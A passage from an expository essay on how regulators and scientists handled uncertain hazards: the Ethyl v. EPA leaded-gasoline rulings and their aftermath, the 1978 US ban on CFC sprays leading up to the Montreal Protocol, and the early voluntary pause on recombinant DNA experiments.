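Ethyl, DuPont and other companies challenged the rule in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, where two of the three judges on a panel sided with them. Judge Malcolm Wilkey wrote in the panel's opinion, reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter as *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), that EPA had to show that car exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies and that this addition caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the public. He did not require EPA to wait for every future injury. But he thought the "best (and only convincing) proof" of potential harm was what had already happened, because cars were already emitting lead and would keep producing the same effects. Without such proof, he thought, regulators would be free to speculate, whereas Congress had meant EPA's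 head to assess risks from facts, as professional gamblers do.

Under this reading, the standard of proof would have been very hard to meet. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell which part of it came from exhaust. Almost everyone breathed the same polluted air, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. They also could not ethically poison volunteers to study the effects.

Judge J. Skelly Wright had dissented from the panel's decision, but when all nine judges reheard the case, he wrote the majority opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976). He pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town without damaging it. He reasoned that to endanger people is to threaten them with harm, so EPA could act on what the agency called "a significant risk of harm".

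Ethyl argued that the harm must at least be probable. Wright replied that danger depends on both the probability and severity of harm, and that the probability needed to justify regulation is inversely proportional to the severity. On that principle, a harm ten times as bad would justify a restriction at a tenth of the probability. He gave no figure for a "significant" risk, saying only that it could be less than "probable".

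Wright also allowed EPA to count lead from all sources together. Suppose exhaust and food each put 30 micrograms of lead into every 100 grams of someone's blood. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but a total of 60 would be a definite threat. If EPA had to show that each source was dangerous by itself, it could never regulate any of them, except perhaps lead paint.

The wording of the act favours Wright. Another section let EPA list a pollutant only if it "has an adverse effect" on health, so Congress knew how to require actual harm. The House had also passed a version that required "specific findings" from scientific evidence before EPA could act against an additive on health grounds, but Congress left that requirement out of the final act.

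Wilkey had a better case on the studies. EPA had rejected some because they did not allow for other sources of lead, then relied on others with the same flaw. The majority replied that studies that find an effect deserve more weight, because the many influences on health tend to hide real effects, but those influences can also create false ones. Inner-city children, for example, lived near more traffic, but many also lived with peeling lead paint. EPA's evidence on adults came partly from traffic police, tunnel workers and garage mechanics, and Wilkey denied that it could be extended to the public.

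The panel and the full court reviewed the same rule, and both left EPA to make the case against leaded gasoline. The full court reached the opposite result mainly because it accepted a lower standard of proof. It also deferred to the agency more than the panel had. It presumed that EPA's decision was valid and asked only whether it had a rational basis, so the companies had to show in court that the rule was unreasonable. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal, and the limits took effect in 1976. Schulz had warned in 1975 that the panel's demand for proof from past events would also threaten any ban on CFCs.

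### Did catalytic converters matter more?

The use of lead in gasoline would have fallen substantially even if EPA had lost the case. Car makers had chosen catalytic converters to meet new limits on smog and carbon monoxide, and lead ruins the catalyst. In January 1973, a separate EPA rule required filling stations to offer essentially lead-free gasoline for the new cars. The legal test for that rule was whether lead would significantly impair an emission control device. Engineers could test this by running engines, without waiting decades for health effects to appear. The appeals court upheld the rule in 1974.

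The health rule's own figures give a rough idea of how much each measure was expected to contribute. EPA had first proposed a limit of 1.25 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline. In the final rule it converted this to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon across all gasoline, leaded and unleaded, with the same total amount of lead. Since 0.5 is 40% of 1.25, the agency must have expected only about 40% of gasoline to contain lead by the end of the five years, because converter cars would burn the rest. Suppose that each leaded gallon would otherwise have kept 2.5 grams, a typical amount in the early 1970s:

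- Converters alone: 0.40 × 2.5 = 1.0 gram per gallon on average
- Converters and the health rule: 0.40 × 1.25 = 0.5 grams per gallon on average

On these figures converters would have provided 1.5 grams of a planned reduction of 2 grams, or three-quarters of it.

Converters reduced the use of leaded gasoline slowly, however, because drivers kept their old cars. In 1976 about 90% of American gasoline still contained lead, although most new cars could not use it. Bridbord and Hanson, who have an interest in showing that their rule mattered, argue that it removed lead faster than converters alone would have, and that it guarded against the development of a new engine that could meet the smog limits on leaded fuel. They also think it encouraged other countries to act, including some that did not require converters. The health case became more important in the 1980s, when the industry tried to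 have the limits relaxed. EPA instead cut the limit to 0.1 grams per leaded gallon starting in 1986, relying heavily on new evidence about blood lead. Converters were probably responsible for most of the early reduction in the United States, but they can't explain why the Soviet Union began removing lead in the late 1960s, before cars with converters were on sale.

### The evidence that came later

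In *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children*, Needleman, Gunnoe and Leviton (1979) reported the kind of study that the 1925 committee had not attempted. They measured the lead in children's baby teeth, because teeth store lead for years while a blood test mainly shows recent exposure. They then gave psychological tests to 58 children with high levels and 100 with low levels. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on average on an IQ test and did worse on tests of attention and speech processing. None of 39 other variables explained the differences. Teachers also rated the behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth the team had analysed, and problems became more common as lead levels rose. The children had no symptoms that a doctor would have diagnosed as lead poisoning.

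Claire Ernhart, a psychologist, told Education Week (1992) that Needleman had left out data from about 100 children and had not properly allowed for other influences on intelligence. An industry-linked group had given her about $60,000 a year in research money for about six years, but her objections were reasonable for an observational study. An EPA panel decided in 1983 that Needleman's results neither supported nor refuted a link, and the agency accepted his findings in 1986 after he had reanalysed the data. A later federal investigation found errors in his published accounts but no scientific misconduct, according to Education Week's *Health Column* (1994). By then the case did not depend on him, as LEAD Action News' *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (1994), an article by a campaign group, counted more than a dozen researchers who had since found harm at lower and lower levels.

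Removing lead from gasoline also tested the industry's claim that exhaust added hardly any lead to people's bodies. In a national survey, average blood lead fell by about 37% between February 1976 and February 1980, as refiners used less lead. The fall remained after analysts adjusted for age, race, income, region and season, and changes in paint or diet were unlikely to explain it. Evidence from other countries makes coincidence a less likely explanation. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) added 38 reports to an earlier review of 17 studies and found that blood lead had declined with the removal of gasoline lead in every country examined.

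Exceptions within those countries include Mumbai and Christchurch, New Zealand. In Mumbai, refiners halved the lead in each litre of gasoline between 1985 and 1995, but blood lead hardly changed. Drivers were burning about twice as much gasoline, so total lead stayed about the same. In Christchurch, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 with no change in the fuel, so less lead from other sources or better laboratory methods must sometimes account for part of a decline. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, and many countries have no repeated measurements.

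Bridbord and Hanson point out that researchers could not have found the effects of very low doses earlier, because virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood before the reductions began. In the late 1970s nearly 80% of children aged one to five still had at least that much, and by the early 1990s fewer than 5% did. By lowering children's lead levels, the restriction had produced the comparison group that Kehoe had looked for in Mexico.

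### How much harm did it do?

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) give the most detailed estimate of lost IQ for the United States in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They calculated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by 2.6 points on average, or about 824 million points in total. For people born before the national blood surveys, they had to estimate childhood blood lead from the amount of lead in the gasoline sold, and they relied on other studies to convert blood lead into lost IQ. Their total includes the effects of lead from paint, food and pipes, so it overstates this group's loss from gasoline alone, and it leaves out everyone who had already died.

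Deaths from leaded gasoline are harder to count. Angrand and colleagues write that it caused millions of premature deaths, mainly through heart and kidney disease, but their review measured blood lead, not deaths. Estimates of deaths from all sources of lead vary widely. The Global Burden of Disease study attributed about 900,000 deaths worldwide in 2019 to lead, while Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2023), two World Bank economists, put lead-related deaths from heart disease and stroke alone at 5.5 million. The gap comes mostly from different estimates of how much lead damages the heart and arteries.

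Algeria, the last country to use leaded gasoline in cars, stopped in 2021. By Angrand and colleagues' count, that was 99 years after the fuel was introduced. Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel in 2026. In October 2023, the EPA formally found that their lead emissions contribute to air pollution that endangers public health, but the finding did not stop sales. A 2024 federal law generally requires American airports that sold leaded aviation fuel in 2022 to keep it available until the end of 2030, unless they offer an approved unleaded fuel that works in nearly all piston aircraft.

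## Why were CFC sprays restricted before any ozone loss had been measured?

American regulators banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The case against CFCs rested on laboratory chemistry, air samples and computer models of the stratosphere, and most of the harm was decades away. In the dispute over leaded gasoline, by contrast, scientists could at least measure lead in people's blood and argue about its effects.

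### From the spray can to the stratosphere

Lovelock had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Molina and Rowland asked where they would eventually go. The two commonest gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, hardly dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and they react with almost nothing near the ground. They last long enough for the slow mixing of the atmosphere to carry them into the stratosphere, where Molina and Rowland expected this sequence:

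1. Between about 20 and 40 kilometres up, a CFC molecule absorbs short-wave ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground, and a chlorine atom breaks off.
2. The chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃): Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
4. The chlorine atom is free again and goes back to step 2.

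Steps 2 and 3 together turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen and leave the chlorine atom unchanged. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere expected each chlorine atom to react with thousands of ozone molecules or oxygen atoms. The chain stops when the chlorine picks up a hydrogen atom and becomes hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone and eventually drifts down to where rain washes it out. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the chlorine lowers the level at which creation and destruction balance instead of removing all the ozone.

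The process is slow because the gases take so long to break up. Their amount in the air stops growing only when as much breaks up each year as people release:

amount at balance = yearly release × average lifetime

Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere on average. In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of production, so they expected the amount to reach 10 to 30 times that level before it levelled off, even if production never rose again. Production was then rising by about 11% a year.

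### Which links had anyone checked?

By the middle of 1975 scientists had tested most of the chain, though some of it only indoors. This is how the evidence stood according to the task force and Schulz:

| Link | Evidence by mid-1975 |
|---|---|
| CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere | Measured: the amount in the air roughly matched total releases |
| They reach the stratosphere | Measured, for CFC-11 |
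| Ultraviolet light frees their chlorine | Shown in the laboratory only |
| Chlorine destroys ozone in a chain | Shown in the laboratory only |
| The ozone layer has thinned | No measurement; the expected loss was too small to detect |

Several groups had calculated the eventual ozone loss, and their answers agreed to within a factor of two. The task force noticed that this was closer agreement than the uncertainty in each calculation would lead one to expect. The groups were relying on much the same chemistry, so their agreement was less reassuring than it might seem.

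The theory could be tested, and could still fail, before any ozone loss was observed. The task force named two discoveries that would undermine it: an unknown process that removed chlorine from the stratosphere, or so much natural chlorine there that CFCs made little difference. It regarded a direct measurement of chlorine or chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere as the most important missing evidence. James Anderson of the University of Michigan had such a measurement to present at a conference in Logan, Utah, in September 1976 (Huntress and Maple, eds., *International Conference on Problems Related to the Stratosphere*, 1977).

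### Do chemicals have rights?

CFC manufacturers wanted regulators to presume the gases safe, but they did not always ask for conclusive proof of harm. In 1976, DuPont researcher Richard Ward told the cosmetics trade in *The Future of Fluorocarbons* that the industry supported a bill in Congress requiring the government to find "probable harm" before it restricted the gases. He called this a "positive burden of proof". Since "probable" means more likely than not, the government could not have restricted sales under this standard because of a serious danger that had a 30% chance of being real.

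Ward also argued for continuing sales in the meantime. He said that if the theory was right and the world delayed action until 1978, the extra ozone loss would peak at 0.5% in the mid-1980s. American sprays would account for just over 0.1%, which for any one person was like moving about eight miles closer to the equator, where sunlight is stronger.

Russell Peterson answered the industry at the Logan conference. He chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, which advised the president, and had spent 26 years as a chemist at DuPont. "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty," he said. Morris quotes this line as a case for precaution in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, but leaves out Peterson's next point, that he did not consider a chemical guilty until proven safe either, since nobody could show absolute safety.

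He proposed instead that once someone had made a responsible claim of damage, the manufacturer would have to show that the product's benefits outweighed its risks. A deodorant spray could fail this test while a refrigerator passed it, even though both contained the same gas.

Peterson illustrated the idea with a dispute he had come across in Alaska. Salmon fishermen blamed loggers for cutting down the trees that shaded the spawning streams, and the loggers replied that nobody could prove this did any harm. Peterson told the loggers that the burden of proof was theirs, because the fishermen had been there first and the loggers were introducing the change. The example does not fit CFCs very well, since they had been on the market for more than forty years and only the accusation was new. Peterson partly conceded this, saying that for an existing product the decision might also depend on how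 risky it was to wait for better information.

One listener used the same comparison as Ward. He told Peterson that a 7% loss of ozone would raise the risk of skin cancer as much as moving 84 miles south, and joked that if this was so horrible, house prices ought to reflect it. The comparison was fair for one family but left out the national total. The task force had estimated that each 1% of ozone lost would cause about 6,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year among light-skinned Americans, with a range of 2,100 to 15,000. A 7% loss would therefore cause about 42,000 extra cases a year, and about 1% of people with these cancers died of them. The comparison also left out crops and wildlife, whose response to the extra radiation nobody could yet predict.

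### Why the task force would not wait for a measured loss

In June 1975 the task force had already called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern" and proposed ending nearly all uses that let CFC-11 and CFC-12 escape into the air, except refilling existing cooling equipment. The restrictions could start by January 1978 if the National Academy of Sciences, which was reviewing the question, confirmed the assessment and no new evidence removed the concern. The task force had in effect made restriction the default once the Academy agreed, but it left the interim rule unchanged, so sales would continue in the meantime.

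Its members gave four reasons for treating this hazard differently from food poisoning or an unguarded machine, where the injury appears at once. People worry less about harm they cannot yet see, so the public's calm did not show that the risk was acceptable. The people who enjoyed the sprays would only partly overlap with those at greatest risk 10 to 40 years later, and almost none of the spray users would be alive in a century. By the time anyone could measure the damage, much of it would already have happened. Finally, ozone would keep falling for about a decade after the last release and might take a century or more to recover.

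The argument about who benefits was relevant to the claim that consumers could decide for themselves whether a spray was worth the risk, but not to how much evidence regulators should demand. The last two reasons do bear on that question, and the figures make a stronger case for them than the task force's wording did. Scientists needed a lasting fall in ozone of 5 to 10% before they could reliably attribute it to human activity. The Academy later forecast that at constant emissions ozone would fall by 3.5% in the first fifty years. On that forecast, regulators who insisted on a measured loss of 5% would still have been waiting in 2026, and the loss would have kept growing after they acted. Rising production would have shortened the wait, but only because the damage would have come sooner.

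These reasons do not show that regulators had to act before any more evidence came in. They could have waited two years for better chemistry without waiting fifty for a measured loss. Schulz suspected that even the shorter wait was a compromise between agencies that wanted to act and agencies that did not. He thought it was pointless, because the Academy was only reviewing published work, as the task force had done. He was partly wrong about that. Early in 1976 chemists realised that some of the stratosphere's chlorine would be tied up in chlorine nitrate, a compound the earlier calculations had left out. For a while it seemed that the theory might need major revision, and the Academy postponed its report for several months to take the compound into account.

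### One petition, two answers

In November 1974, the Natural Resources Defense Council asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household goods, to ban CFC sprays. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975), the petition cited a Harvard scientist's prediction that ozone would fall by 10% within 15 years if CFC use continued at the same rate. That prediction was far more alarming than the forecasts that followed.

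In July 1975 the commissioners voted three to two to deny the petition "without prejudice", so that the council could try again. The CPSC explained that the task force had recommended waiting for the Academy, and it did not find that the sprays were safe.

The Academy's committee estimated in September 1976 that if emissions stayed at their 1973 level, ozone would eventually fall by about 7%, with a range of 2 to 20%. The committee wrote that some regulation was "almost certain to be necessary", but it could not yet say when or how strict the regulation should be. According to the magazine Resources, the committee also calculated that waiting until 1979 to halve emissions, instead of halving them in 1977, would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of 1%, and might cause fewer than five deaths a year after more than a century. Further measurements in those two years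 were likely to narrow the uncertainty considerably.

At Logan a few days later, Peterson pointed out that the Academy and the task force had reached essentially the same scientific conclusions but given different advice. He attributed this to a difference in values, which scientists were no better qualified to settle than anyone else. At the same meeting James Merritt, who represented the cosmetics companies, called for a "supreme court of science" to decide such disputes. Such a court would not have resolved this disagreement, because the two groups agreed about the science.

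The agencies acted once the Academy had confirmed the theory, which was the condition the task force had set, although still no one had detected any loss of ozone. Within weeks, the Food and Drug Administration and the EPA announced plans to phase out CFC sprays. On 24 November the CPSC granted the petition it had refused sixteen months earlier, saying that the sprays now appeared to present an "unreasonable risk of injury".

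Peterson had explained that starting at once did not mean ignoring the Academy, because federal rules take so long to write that new findings could still influence the final decision. But with a rule in preparation, the ban would go ahead unless somebody found a reason to stop it.

### The standard that the ban did not use

While the agencies were drafting the ban, Congress wrote a standard of proof for ozone into the Clean Air Act. Its *Public Law 95-95* (1977) required the head of the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere, if that effect might reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. This standard was much weaker than the proof of probable harm that the industry had wanted, and close to the reading of "endanger" that had recently won in the leaded gasoline case.

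The EPA had proposed the spray ban three months before this wording was enacted, under a different law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and Congress expressly let that proceeding continue. The new standard mattered for the remaining uses, mainly refrigerants and foams, but the EPA issued no restrictions on those for a decade. The law required the agency's head to act on his own judgment of the danger and to consider cost and feasibility. The low standard of proof made a rule easier to defend, but issuing one still depended on his willingness to act.

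### What the spray ban cost

The three agencies issued the final rules in March 1978. Factories had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October, companies had to stop filling cans with them two months later, and interstate shipments ended in April 1979. Shops could sell what they already had. The agencies exempted sprays they considered essential, such as asthma inhalers and some aircraft maintenance products.

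In June 1975 DuPont asked for three years to complete the research, and the first step of the ban came three years and four months later. The last step came in 1979, the year the Academy had used in its example of a delay that would do little harm. The argument over the default lasted so long that each side got roughly the interim rule that the other side's experts had called harmless.

The CPSC published the EPA's estimates of the cost in May 1977:

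- The spray industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years.
- Consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year, because sprays without CFCs usually cost 8 to 19 cents less.

The ban's estimated net effect ranges from a loss of $209 million a year to a gain of $71 million. Both figures are small compared with those in the industry's warnings. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont spoke of industries worth $8 billion a year and 200,000 jobs. But that total covered businesses that depended on CFCs in general, including refrigeration, which the ban did not affect. The net estimates also leave out some disadvantages of the substitutes. Hydrocarbon propellants catch fire easily, and hand pumps make a coarser spray.

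Many buyers had not waited for the government. Johnson Wax announced in June 1975 that it would give up CFCs, and other large brands followed. Emissions from American sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), a drop of about 40% before the ban began. The Federal Register (1993) credits the ban with cutting the use of CFCs in sprays by about 95%, and total American use by nearly half, but worried shoppers and cautious companies must have caused part of those reductions.

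### Same evidence, different rules

Other governments had access to the same evidence. In June 1975 a member of the British parliament asked for a ban on CFC sprays, and the minister replied that an appraisal was under way (Hansard, 1975). The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977) gives the Academy's forecast of 7% ozone loss and its range of 2 to 20%. The Commission then dwelt on the weaknesses of the theory, such as its reliance on models that treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column. It also noted that ozone naturally varied by much more than the gases were expected to change it in the short term. In 1978, according to a text on EU Monitor, the European Community wanted its spray and foam industries to step up research into alternatives. In 1980 it agreed to cut the use of CFCs in sprays by 30% from the 1976 level, whereas the United States had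 cut almost all such use. Japan was also more cautious than the United States about restricting CFCs.

Some European countries also acted early. Sweden had a spray ban ready for June 1979, and the Netherlands required warning labels. But most European regulators treated an estimated ozone loss of 7%, possibly as low as 2% or as high as 20%, as a reason to find out more, while American regulators treated it as a reason to act. This difference shows that the evidence did not force any particular decision.

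It is harder to say that the choice of default caused the difference. American consumers had already turned against CFC sprays, so by 1977 American producers were defending a shrinking market, while companies such as Imperial Chemical Industries still had a healthy one. European producers also stood to gain if the Americans alone stopped. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost about 20% of the world market because of the American ban. Governments also dealt with industry differently. A British speaker at Logan told Peterson that his country preferred agreements with industry to regulations, and had cut its use of the pesticide DDT by 95% that way. Peterson replied that "nice friendly bull sessions" would not be enough.

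A comparison within the United States removes some of these complications. Gas leaking from an old refrigerator destroyed as much ozone as the same gas from a can of hairspray, yet the same agencies, using the same studies, banned only its use in sprays. The law at first explained part of this difference, since in 1975 no agency had power over car air conditioners or industrial cooling, but the Toxic Substances Control Act provided that power the next year. The remaining difference was how easily people could do without each product. Peterson estimated that a roll-on deodorant sold for about half as much as a spray, while the known alternatives for refrigerators included ammonia, which is toxic. The agencies' decision came close to the test he proposed, which would keep useful products on the market and remove trivial ones.

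### The forecasts move, and the pressure goes

Chemists kept remeasuring how fast the reactions in the stratosphere run, and each revision changed the forecast:

| Academy reports | Predicted eventual loss | What the EPA did about CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% | Proposed the spray ban, then issued it |
| 1979 | About 16% | Proposed wider limits in 1980 but never adopted them |
| 1982 and 1983 | About 2 to 4% | Pursued no new limits |

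All these figures except the first come from Maxwell and Briscoe. The worst forecast led to no new restriction. The public had cared about sprays, and once they were gone there was little interest in coolants and foams. The industry formed an alliance to oppose the 1980 proposal, and the Reagan administration, which took office the next year, did not want to pursue it. All of these forecasts also fall within the 2 to 20% range the Academy had given in 1976, so anyone who took that range seriously had little reason to be much more worried in 1979 or much less worried in 1983.

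DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes in the early 1980s. Its scientists had found several candidates, but these were too toxic or too expensive, and the company reasoned that nobody would pay more for a new coolant while the old one remained legal. Regulators, in turn, hesitated to restrict CFCs because industry had no good substitutes, so the presumption of safety was partly self-sustaining. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the decline in sprays.

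### A hole that nobody had predicted

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had been falling steeply each spring. By 1984, October levels were down by about a third or more. Models had predicted a decline of only a few per cent over several decades.

The discovery of the ozone hole ended the argument about whether ozone could fall by a measurable amount, but it did not show that CFCs were to blame. Some scientists suspected natural changes in the winds or the sun. The discovery embarrassed both sides, since the models behind the case for regulation had missed the largest loss of ozone ever seen. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger "even if it was not a scientific one". Still, it was a good reason for more caution, because companies had argued for years that the gaps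 in the models would probably turn out in their favour, and one of those gaps had hidden a much larger loss.

In 1974, Molina and Rowland wrote that their calculations covered only reactions between gases and that almost nothing was known about chlorine's reactions on particles. In the Antarctic winter, thin clouds of frozen particles form in the stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which normally keep chlorine from destroying ozone, react with each other on those particles and release chlorine. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone within weeks. In 1976, chlorine nitrate had seemed likely to show that CFCs were not a serious threat to ozone.

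### Why DuPont changed its mind

In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFC production. The company said it was following the science, and this claim has some support. Three months earlier two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, had run the standard models with realistic growth in production, and in almost every case the models predicted a significant fall in ozone. They did not rely on the Antarctic hole, whose cause was still in dispute. But the models had been available earlier, and a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report had used similar ones.

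Maxwell and Briscoe think that money mattered to DuPont at least as much as the science. CFCs had become a cheap bulk chemical with low profits. Substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times the price, and DuPont had good reason to think it could make them better than most of its rivals could. It needed governments to create a market for them by making CFCs scarce. Steed also thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted decisively to prevent them, and global limits would at least apply to European competitors. DuPont's scientific reasons may still have been sincere, since the evidence and the company's interests had begun to support the same policy. But those interests do suggest why the company found weaker reasons to wait so persuasive in 1975, when a restriction could only reduce its sales.

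DuPont had promised years earlier to stop producing CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous. At the start of March 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3% since 1969, after allowing for natural variation. Within days, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

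### What was still unproved in Montreal

In the spring of 1985, governments adopted the first global agreement on ozone, the Vienna Convention, but it set no limits on CFCs. They agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987. Countries would cut their production and imports of the main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The protocol also placed a freeze on halons, a related group of gases used in fire extinguishers.

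The negotiators in Montreal still lacked two important pieces of evidence. Nobody had yet established a global loss of ozone beyond natural variation; the panel reported one six months later. The cause of the Antarctic hole was also unconfirmed. The scientists who went there in 1986 said only that chlorine chemistry "probably plays an important role". During the weeks of the Montreal meeting, a NASA aircraft was flying James Anderson's instruments into the hole. The measurements showed that ozone fell sharply just where chlorine monoxide was high, but the scientists released their results only after the signing.

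The diplomats acted on a prediction, as the American agencies had in 1977, but they had a stronger case. Anderson and others had measured chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, which removed the largest doubt of 1975, and the largest producer no longer objected. Halving production was also easier to accept than a ban, because governments could tighten the treaty later, or relax it if the theory proved wrong. They tightened it, and by 1996 the richer countries had stopped producing CFCs for nearly all uses. The rest of the world followed by 2010.

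### The world without controls

In 2009, Newman, Oman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals had kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Sunburn-causing ultraviolet radiation more than doubled in the northern summer. Other studies of this kind that Morris mentions also found severe worldwide losses by mid-century.

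The simulation is good evidence that the controls as a whole prevented a disaster, but it is little help in judging the spray ban alone, because it leaves out any human response even as two-thirds of the ozone disappears. The Antarctic hole would have appeared in the 1980s with or without the American ban, and governments would presumably have responded to it. The early restriction kept a large amount of chlorine out of the stratosphere and showed companies that they could replace CFCs in at least one big market. Nobody can calculate how much later the treaty would have come without the ban.

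The forecast of a slow recovery has held up well. The scientific panel that advises the treaty's members reported in 2022 that if current policies continued, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic recovery would come seventy years after the richer countries stopped producing CFCs.

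## Why did biologists treat recombinant DNA as dangerous, and why did they stop?

In July 1974 eleven American biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA. Several of them used the technique themselves. They knew of nobody who had fallen ill from it, and no regulator had demanded a halt. Unlike the makers of leaded gasoline and CFCs, these researchers presumed that some of their own work was dangerous. Most of the restrictions that followed were gone by about 1982.

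### What could go wrong?

The technique depends on enzymes that cut DNA at particular points. One of them, EcoRI, leaves loose ends that stick to any other DNA cut the same way. A researcher can therefore join a gene from a virus or a frog to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a species that also lives in the human gut. Biologists feared that harm might reach the public like this:

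1. A researcher puts a dangerous gene into *E. coli*, such as one from a tumour virus or one that makes bacteria resist an antibiotic.
2. Some of the bacteria leave the laboratory, perhaps inside a worker who has swallowed or inhaled them.
3. They survive in the gut, or pass the plasmid to other bacteria that do.
4. The gene causes cancer, produces a toxin or makes an infection untreatable.
5. The bacteria spread to other people.

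After the first step, four more things had to go wrong to cause an epidemic. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of an epidemic would be 1 in 100 million, but if each had a 1 in 3 chance, it would be 1 in 81. In 1974 nobody could say which estimate was closer.

The second step was easy to believe. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that researchers handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981. At Stanford University, the biochemist Paul Berg had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40, a monkey virus they worked with. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that all of them had been exposed, though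 none was ill.

The fourth step was more doubtful. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. But some early polio vaccine had contained SV40, and by 1973 researchers had found no change in cancer rates among the several million people who received it. This was somewhat reassuring about the virus, but it did not show what would happen if bacteria in someone's gut copied its DNA for years.

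### The researchers stop themselves

Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, planned to copy SV40 genes in *E. coli* to study how the virus causes tumours. She described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York in June 1971. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object that the experiment would put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in people.

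At first, Berg saw no real danger. He asked other scientists what they thought, and that summer he discussed the hazards with some eighty people at a course in Sicily, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts. He then called off the experiment. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. Berg applied this standard only to one experiment of his own, which he was free to postpone.

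The pause did set Berg's laboratory back. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague discovered how easily DNA cut with the enzyme EcoRI can be joined. She used this method to make molecules that might have multiplied in *E. coli*, then destroyed them because of the possible hazard. The next year Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco became the first to clone genes in bacteria, and they were later named as the inventors on the technique's patents.

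Berg also organised a meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Francis Black of Yale warned that spending on safety would delay the control of cancer. He said that even five or ten deaths might be few compared with the lives that faster research would save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no part in the research or in the fame it might bring. Black was worried about false alarms and Watson about missed hazards, and neither had figures for how likely those deaths were.

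In June 1973 Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a scientific meeting in New Hampshire, that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards. With half a day left, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. In a letter published in *Science*, they warned that some hybrid molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public. The Academy asked Berg to take charge.

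Berg's committee met for one day in April 1974. The letter it produced in July asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- Type I: making new plasmids that would give bacteria an antibiotic resistance, or an ability to produce toxins, that their strain did not already have.
- Type II: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The letter asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" plans to join other animal DNA to plasmids. Research outside these groups could continue. The authors assumed by default that the deferred experiments were dangerous and asked scientists to pause them in the meantime. The pause was voluntary, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed it.

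Under the letter's terms, the pause could end once scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate methods to prevent the molecules from spreading. The second condition meant that the work could resume before anybody knew how dangerous it was.

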